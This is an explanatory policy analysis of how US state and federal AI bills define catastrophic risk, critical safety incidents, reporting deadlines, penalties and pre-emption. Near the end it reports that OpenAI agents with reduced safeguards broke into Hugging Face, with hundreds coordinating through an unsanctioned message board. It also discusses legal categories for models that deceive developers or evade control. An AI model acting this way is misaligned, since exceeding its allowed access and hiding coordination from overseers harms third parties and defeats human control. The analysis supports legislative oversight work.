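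The exception for public information was also unclear. It applied to information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get from other sources. The commentary *my takes on sb 1047* points out that in American injury law, the ordinary person knows that ice makes roads slippery but perhaps not much about computers. If instructions for a weapon were online in jargon that only a specialist could follow, and a chatbot explained the jargon, a court would have had to decide whether the instructions were already accessible to an ordinary person.

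### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Much of the public argument was about how sure a developer had to be that a model was safe. Critics complained that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called virtually impossible. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) replies that the bill at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. But the charge would have been perjury, which in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified.

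The legislature nevertheless replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped the reference to perjury. Under reasonable care, the usual test in American injury law, people must take the precautions a sensible person would take in the same position. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi welcomed it as the default standard in common law, under which nobody has to "prove" anything.

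The new standard was still imprecise. The California Legislature listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer whose precautions matched its competitors' would therefore have had a good argument that it had taken reasonable care, but a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

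Brookings judges that the change probably meant less rigour about safety but more legal certainty, since courts have applied reasonable care for centuries. This seems right, and it means that a vague term judges have already explained can be easier to comply with than a new term that is no vaguer. Brookings considers another amendment more significant. At Anthropic's request, the legislature barred the state's Attorney General from suing unless a critical harm had happened or was imminent.

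Critics had a stronger case about the "full shutdown" requirement. From June, the bill applied it to copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer", but also to "a covered model" without that limit. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download cannot shut down other people's copies, so they had reason to worry. The final text limited the requirement to models the developer controlled.

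### What the veto turned on

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objects to how SB 1047 chose which models to regulate. The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, and Newsom doubts that cost and computation were the right basis for regulation. He does not complain about unclear definitions, and he mentions neither "critical harm" nor "reasonable care".

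Newsom gave two reasons for the veto. One was that smaller, specialised models might become "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The other was that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. For example, it would have covered a frontier model that sorted a hospital's emails but not a small model that recommended drug doses.

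The second reason resembles the engineering view that safety depends on the setting. It is a weaker argument against SB 1047, because the bill was about disasters that users unknown to the developer might cause with a general-purpose model. Nobody could assess the setting in advance. A separate law could have covered the dosing software.

Newsom understood which models SB 1047's definition of "covered model" included, and he thought they were the wrong ones. The veto was in that sense a dispute over a definition, but clearer drafting would not have changed his view.

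Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 makes his stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 look less important. SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with large revenues, so it does no more about small, dangerous models. The legislature acknowledges this gap in the text of the law and says that more legislation may be needed. The bills differed more in what they required of developers. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, required yearly audits and created a state board, whereas SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

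### How SB 53's central definition changed

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. It advised legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger AI models add beyond what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. Wiener's next draft used the term "catastrophic risk". *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that July, gives the definition and the first amendments. The table compares that draft with the vetoed bill and the enacted law.

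| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, early July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| What counts together | A series of cyberattacks can count as one harm | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
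| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions | Any that a model conducts or assists | Those a model conducts with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other harms of similar severity | Included | Not included | Not included |

The July draft also defined "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do any of four things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conduct or assist in a cyberattack; commit certain crimes with limited human intervention; or evade control. A risk was catastrophic only if it involved one of these capabilities. In September the drafters removed the term and put a shorter list in the definition of catastrophic risk.

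The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on the scale in the table through an incident of one of three kinds:

1. The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one of the four kinds of weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
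3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The change in wording that came with the merger affects how the law treats misuse. Suppose criminals use a model to write the code for an attack on a chain of hospitals, and direct each step themselves. The July draft covered this because the model assisted in a cyberattack. The enacted text appears not to, because the criminals supervise the model. If they gave it one instruction and left it to work alone, the attack could qualify. The law covers both misuse and autonomous action for weapons, but mainly autonomous action for cyberattacks.

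The drafters also changed the exception for public information. It now covers information that the public could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The new wording drops the unclear reference to an "ordinary person." It also addresses a gap that the committee noticed in 2024, when the exception might have covered information that was online only because another AI had produced it.

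### Counting people, incidents and money

The law's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If a frontier model evades its developer's control and causes an industrial accident, the harm meets the threshold if 51 people are seriously injured, but not if 50 are. The natural reading counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an accident with 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would also meet it. Legislative summaries shortened the test to "50 deaths", which would exclude that accident.

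Two separate incidents with 30 deaths each do not qualify, because the threshold of more than 50 deaths applies to a "single incident". The enacted text can therefore be narrower than the July draft, even though its death threshold is lower. Four linked attacks with 30 deaths each would have passed the July threshold as one scheme with 120 deaths, but none of them qualifies by itself under the enacted text.

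Lawyers could still argue about what a single incident is, since the law doesn't define it. If an AI agent acts on one instruction and disables four hospitals within an hour, a prosecutor might count one incident and the developer four. The law doesn't define "serious injury" either, so the outcome could depend on whether the 51st person's broken wrist counts as serious.

The property damage must exceed $1 billion. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share prices does not count. If a cyberattack destroyed $600 million of equipment and the victim's shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $600 million would count, which is below the threshold.

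A larger uncertainty is about probability. Britain's workplace regulator puts figures on the acceptable probability of a death. California specifies the number of deaths almost exactly but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". A developer that estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of 51 deaths would have to decide for itself whether that was material. The precise numbers therefore make it easier to classify a disaster afterwards than to decide beforehand which risks to manage.

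### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A "critical safety incident" is an event that a developer must report to the state. The July draft and the enacted law both list four kinds, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the drafters had limited some of them to incidents that actually cause harm. In the table, "weights" are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model responds.

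| Incident | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
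| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always reportable | Only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The threshold of 50 people applies only to the second kind, while one injured person is enough for the first and third. If the hospital's dosing assistant ran on a frontier model, changed prescriptions by itself and injured a patient before anyone could stop it, the developer might have to report a loss of control. An ordinary overdose caused by a misread body weight would fit none of the four kinds, even if the patient died.

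The physical harm requirement leaves out events that a government would probably want to know about. A foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of a leading model and use them quietly for a year without creating a reportable incident. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, over which California has sued OpenAI, would count as a loss of control only if someone died or was injured. The legislature said it wanted the state to be able to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, but only the fourth kind of incident can be reported before anyone is harmed.

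An amendment from July 2025 would have served that purpose better. It added a fifth kind of incident, in which a model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time. The enacted law omits this provision, so reaching a threshold is not an incident. When OpenAI found that its Astra model had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the amendment would have required the company to tell the Attorney General within 15 days.

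SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" a second time, in its protections for employees who report dangers. This wider definition counts the theft of model weights if it leads to property damage, even if nobody gets hurt, and it covers models below the frontier threshold. It helps determine which employees are protected, because the law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. It doesn't widen the company's duty to report, so a compliance officer who copied it into the company's procedures for reporting incidents would get that duty wrong.

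### Deadlines and penalties

Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 also requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Business groups objected that a company might not know all the facts after 15 days. The law partly addresses this by letting developers amend their reports. It protects employees who speak up only if they have reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and the groups also objected that such terms are "inherently subjective". This complaint has some merit, because experts who work on new models often disagree about how dangerous they are and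 employees have to judge the danger before any court does, but a test that required certainty would protect almost nobody.

A company that violates SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 1047 would have allowed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million minimum, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

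The definition of a "large frontier developer" leaves a gap in the penalty clause. Every "frontier developer" has to report incidents, but the penalty applies only to a large one, whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with $400 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law without being liable for this penalty. For a company just above the threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

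### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but not the capabilities that make a model dangerous. Each large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The state doesn't approve the thresholds, but the developer must comply with its published framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

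In 2024, before SB 53 existed, Anthropic finished some evaluations three days late. Under the law, missing such a deadline in a published framework could cost a company up to $1 million, even if it acted in good faith, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements and not failures to follow the framework. A company can give itself more time in future, as Anthropic later did, if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

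This arrangement turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty without requiring legislators to write technical tests that might soon be out of date. It also gives companies a reason to make their frameworks vaguer, because the Attorney General can more easily check a promise to halt development when a model passes a specific test than a promise to consider appropriate measures. The law limits this only slightly, by requiring companies to address ten listed topics and explain material changes.

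The law also allows two companies to judge the same model differently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use different tests for automated AI research, so a model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's. California would treat both companies as compliant if each followed its own framework.

### Definitions under yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result.

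The present test for a frontier model does fairly well on these points. A developer adds up all the computing used to train the model, including later training. If it spent 7 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold of 10^26. Outsiders would have more trouble checking the total, since they depend largely on the developer's figures. The test may also become less useful as better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

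Officials' power to change the law's thresholds shrank between SB 1047 and the enacted SB 53. SB 1047 told a state agency to update the computing thresholds by regulation. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General. The enacted law lets the Department of Technology only advise, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the thresholds. This gives companies stability, because officials can't bring them under the law by changing a definition.

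The department must assess every year whether the law applies to the right companies, but nobody has to assess whether its definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" cover the right events. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, also starting in January 2027, which may provide some evidence. The incident reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will have difficulty seeing how a company interpreted "loss of control" or "materially increased". The definition of catastrophic risk may also matter outside California, since New York has aligned its own law with SB 53.

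SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures each year. If prices rose by 3% a year, $1 billion in 2035 would be worth about $744 million in 2025 money, so the law would count somewhat smaller disasters as catastrophic even without an amendment. The threshold of 50 people would stay the same.

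## New York's RAISE Act and the federal bills of 2026

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a law on frontier AI, in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The two states started with different definitions, but the final text of New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the state's original wording with California's. Members of Congress then borrowed California's wording and made further changes.

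### The terms New York passed first

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators passed it, addressed "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence counted.

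The bill set unusually detailed conditions for holding a developer responsible for misuse. If a terrorist used a chatbot's instructions to make a nerve agent, the developer would be responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor in the attack, the terrorist's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. California's test is only whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

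New York also prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploying" included a company's own use of the model, except for purposes such as development and testing, so a company could not avoid the prohibition by using a dangerous model only internally.

A "safety incident" was either a critical harm or one of four lesser events:

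- a model acting by itself in a way no user had asked for;
- theft, leak or escape of a model's weights;
- a critical failure of the developer's controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

An event could count as a safety incident even if nobody was hurt, but anything short of critical harm had to give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That condition was necessary because AI agents often do small things that nobody asked for. It also left the hardest judgement to the company, which would have had to decide whether a strange episode was evidence of such a risk.

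### Why the governor wanted California's wording

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill in return for later changes, which the legislature passes as a "chapter amendment". Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its entire text with that of California's law, SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her opening proposal as nearly verbatim SB 53. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators had won back some additions to California's text.

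One reason to align the laws was the cost to the same few companies of complying with both. Law firm Morrison Foerster expects the amendment to make compliance easier, according to its *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Politics in Washington may have been another reason. President Trump had signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), and state laws are harder to dismiss as a patchwork when two large states use the same definitions.

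A desire for uniformity doesn't fully explain Hochul's proposal, because New York could have adopted California's definitions and kept its own prohibition on releasing dangerous models. Route Fifty called California's law weaker and reported that wealthy developers had obtained significant changes to it.

### A lower number and a weaker law

The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", and "safety incident" with California's "critical safety incident".

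The legislature lowered the law's threshold from 100 people killed or seriously injured to 51, so an attack with a biological weapon that killed 60 people would now exceed it. But the legislature also removed the prohibition on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk, so the threshold now determines only which risks a company has to assess and disclose.

The new definition of an incident is also narrower in ways the number doesn't show. The table covers only cases where the developer's model is above the computing threshold and the event shows an increased risk of disaster. The last column covers the federal FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026.

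| Event | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, signed March 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A model escapes its developer's control and nobody is hurt | Reportable | Not reportable, unless it also deceived the developer to get round controls | Reportable |
| A model escapes control and injures one person | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |

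New York adopted California's definition, including its main gap. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably have been a safety incident under the 2025 bill, but the signed law would usually not require a report if nobody was hurt.

The legislature also dropped a clause on distillation, the training of a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The 2025 bill covered a distilled model if its computing cost more than $5 million. The signed law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a distilled model with abilities similar to the larger model's could fall outside it.

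The two states could still apply these identical definitions differently, because two attorneys general will enforce them in separate court systems and neither state defines "single incident". Even a specialist's summary can introduce a difference. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists "evades control" as a catastrophic risk only when the model does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute attaches that condition to deception in its definition of an incident, not to evading control. Adding it to evading control would make the definition of catastrophic risk circular, because the condition itself uses that term.

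### Complying with both states from January 2027

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large frontier developer can write one safety framework and one transparency report for each new model and use them in both states because the required contents are the same, though its other duties differ between the states.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
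| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No |

If a developer concludes at 9 a.m. on Friday 8 January that its model escaped control and injured someone, it must report to New York by 9 a.m. on Monday. California would allow until 23 January. A company will probably prepare both reports by New York's deadline. New York also adopted California's 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

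New York's 72-hour reporting period can also start before the company is certain an incident has occurred, because it runs from when the company learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. The company can correct its report later. An engineer's message on Friday night could start the period while managers are still debating what happened, so the company needs a rule for who reads such messages and who decides.

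Large developers also have to send New York a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, unless they agree on a different schedule. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Operating without a current disclosure statement can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

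The most important difference may be the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law. It can issue regulations to implement the act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". California gave no agency a comparable power. The New York office can't rewrite the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, but it could try to require reports on events that the definition of an incident leaves out, such as a theft of weights in which nobody is hurt. A developer might sue, arguing that the legislature had deliberately excluded those events.

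### The FRONTIER Act: California's risk, a different test

In July 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. It uses California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but changes which kinds of help from a model count. California counts "expert-level assistance" with four types of weapon, while the federal bill adds cyber weapons and counts any assistance "that is not publicly available". The federal bill might therefore cover an attack on hospitals that criminals direct step by step using code from a model. California's definition probably doesn't cover such an attack. The federal bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so a court might have to decide whether ordinary malware is one.

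The bill goes further than either state law by setting a test for how much risk is acceptable. A developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 20,000 people. That is an average of 20 deaths a year. If the model also helps doctors save 100 lives a year, its benefits outweigh the risk and it passes the federal test. Even if a cheap safeguard would reduce the expected deaths from 20 to 1, the test, read literally, doesn't require the developer to add it, because the model has already passed. Britain's workplace regulator would expect the safeguard under its "reasonably practicable" rule. The federal test also allows benefits to one group to justify danger to another.

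The Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations to apply this test to "very large" developers, meaning companies that, over the previous three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. These organisations would have a reason to be strict, because one could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the test. The exception would be if the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

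A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and decide which changes to a model are large enough to require a new assessment. The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which companies and models the bill covers. The bill directs the official to consider improvements in algorithms when doing so. But if better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the sensible response would be to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do.

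According to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, even one that a developer uses only internally. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a possibility of harm, so it could be "present" even if the harm were years away, though the drafters may have meant that a disaster has to be close. If the emergency power depends on this term, the Secretary and a developer could easily disagree about when it applies.

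### MONITOR and SAFE: more power for the regulator

By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and there were two competing bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
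| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before a model's release | Binding government standards, with power to block a release |
| Status in early December 2026 | July version in committee, revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor | Announced for introduction on 3 December | Discussion draft |

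Two bills could define catastrophic risk in the same words and still lead to opposite results when it is unclear whether a model meets the definition. Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, a company needs permission before release, so an unclear case delays the release. If a regulator has to act to stop a model, an unclear case is more likely to result in a release.

The SAFE AI Act would leave more of the definition of safety to officials. The government would set safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This resembles CSET's definition of safety as research on unintended behaviour, but under the bill a developer's liability would depend on what it had intended. A developer that gave its agent broad instructions might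 argue that it had intended whatever followed, though after a break-in this would mean claiming that it had intended the break-in.

The draft would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre require companies to set and observe limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. To require limits on growth, the centre would need a measure of how fast capabilities are growing that a court could enforce. Anthropic has already had to clarify such a measure in its own policy.

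Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is the delay before most of these measures take effect. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other provisions would not start for 18 months. If the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the July FRONTIER Act as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer announced an outline of their bill on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Schiff's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, presents the MONITOR Act as oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the current session ends on 3 January 2027, so the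 sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them, and can change the definitions when they do.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had circulated its own proposal to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could reportedly block a model only over a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California uses essentially the same threshold, but mainly to determine what a company has to assess and disclose, not when the government can block a model.

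One objection to the threshold is that it seems to value each person at $20 million, since harm to 50 people and damage of $1 billion trigger the same power. But legislators can choose two triggers for one duty without regarding them as equally bad, and California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all use this pair of numbers. The more serious problem is that a model certain to kill 40 people would fall below the threshold.

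Critics can also object that the government would act too late. The threshold alone would not cause the delay, since it is based on risk and doesn't require anyone to die first, but the procedure might. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

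The draft requires outside evaluators but lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Hashim does credit the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act's treatment of company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

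In reply, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms. His reply left the 50-person threshold and the role of the courts unresolved.

Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's business interests and its fear of an executive branch that had already targeted the company. A company in that position can reasonably argue for letting a court check the government's decisions, but it is harder to justify having the court weigh only the harm of blocking a model.

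### Which state laws a federal definition would displace

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, so the definition of that subject determines which state laws remain in force. A broad definition of AI safety lets an ordinary safety law protect people from more kinds of harm, but in a pre-emption clause it can remove protection. If Congress overrode all state laws on "AI safety" and a court adopted IBM's definition, which includes bias and privacy, states could lose their rules on biased hiring software. Those rules would remain in force if Congress overrode only state rules on reporting catastrophic incidents.

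The argument became urgent in June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also contained rules on transparency, incident reports and independent verification for frontier models. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defends it as a "single standard backed by multiple enforcers", because state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

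Which state laws a single federal standard would replace depends on its wording. For example, a state law might require hospitals to test dosing software on children's records. A clause covering rules for "AI models" might override that law, because the software contains one. A clause covering "frontier developers" would leave it in place, because the duty falls on the hospital. But if the state placed the same duty on the company that trained the underlying frontier model, the second clause could also override the law, and the state could then protect the same patients only by regulating a different company.

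The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and Nat Purser of the policy group AVERI praised its "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The LessWrong post describes a limit on *new* state laws about transparency, outside audits and incident reports for frontier AI, but Hashim writes that the act would override laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under the first reading but not the second. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption clause and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

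Anthropic's draft would have gone further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A state judge asked to suspend a chatbot might then have to decide whether the request concerned catastrophic risk, in which case the judge could not grant it, or children's safety, which the draft left to the states.

By September the political mood had changed. In an open letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go further. None of the three bills in December overrides stronger state laws, but it can be hard to decide which law is stronger. For example, a state law that required reports within 24 hours, but only after incidents that harmed more than 100 people, could be stricter than a federal law on deadlines and weaker on which incidents must be reported.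 A clause that compared the laws one duty at a time would avoid much of this difficulty.

### A number, a duty or a regulator

Legislators have decided how much risk is too much by putting a number in the statute, imposing a general duty to be careful, or telling a regulator to work out the details.

A numerical threshold works best when a company can measure the quantity in advance, as it can with training operations but not with the victims of a future disaster. Thresholds also become outdated, and the FRONTIER Act would let an official correct them in only one direction.

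A general duty covers dangers that the drafters did not foresee. New York's original prohibition on "unreasonable risk" could have applied, without an amendment, to any new kind of failure that could cause critical harm. But the developer would have had to judge what was reasonable, risking a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. Courts could eventually clarify the duty, but mostly through cases brought after something had gone wrong. A duty of care therefore works better alongside other rules than in place of them.

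Delegation lets specialists write detailed tests and change them as models improve. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want the government to set binding standards because they do not trust companies to write their own. But delegation depends on the regulator's competence and independence, and the Commerce Department's current testing centre is small and has no permanent director. A hostile administration could also use a vague power against a company it disliked, which seems to have worried Anthropic. Congress can limit that danger by specifying which harms the regulator may consider and by giving companies a prompt appeal. Delegating without specifying the harms risks another dispute like the one over benzene.

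The methods suit different parts of a law. Numbers work well for setting which companies have duties and how quickly they must report. A regulator is better placed to choose the tests a model must pass, because those tests may need to change several times a year. A general duty can cover what the tests miss. New York's first bill had numbers and a general duty. In the signed law, legislators kept the numbers but replaced the general duty, a prohibition that courts could have enforced, with a regulatory office that can demand more information but has no clear power to stop a release.

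## Three harms tested against each definition

The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same harms. Three show the differences well: a lending model that approves fewer mortgages for some groups, a death that a lawsuit links to conversations with a chatbot, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### The three cases

The first case is IBM's hypothetical example of bias, in which a lender's AI learns from discriminatory data and then approves fewer mortgages for people from some backgrounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's model approves 700 of every 1,000 majority applicants but only 560 of every 1,000 minority applicants with similar finances. Nobody is injured, and the software runs without errors.

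The second test case is a teenager's suicide that a chatbot allegedly encouraged. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the states allege the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it. The Florida Attorney General, who had sued in June, alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that the product was safe.

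OpenAI acknowledges the main facts of the third case. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which it had reduced their safeguards. It called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's longer account, adds that the models obtained limited private data and that OpenAI's customers' data was not affected.

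OpenAI let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises by two METR staff and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unsanctioned message board (Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so their report is better evidence of what the agents did than of whether the company was careless.

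### How each definition treats them

The table applies each text to these facts. The answers are readings of the wording, not legal findings. CSET defines a field, so "yes" in its row means that research on the cause of the harm would be AI safety research. The British row uses the remit the institute has had since February 2025.

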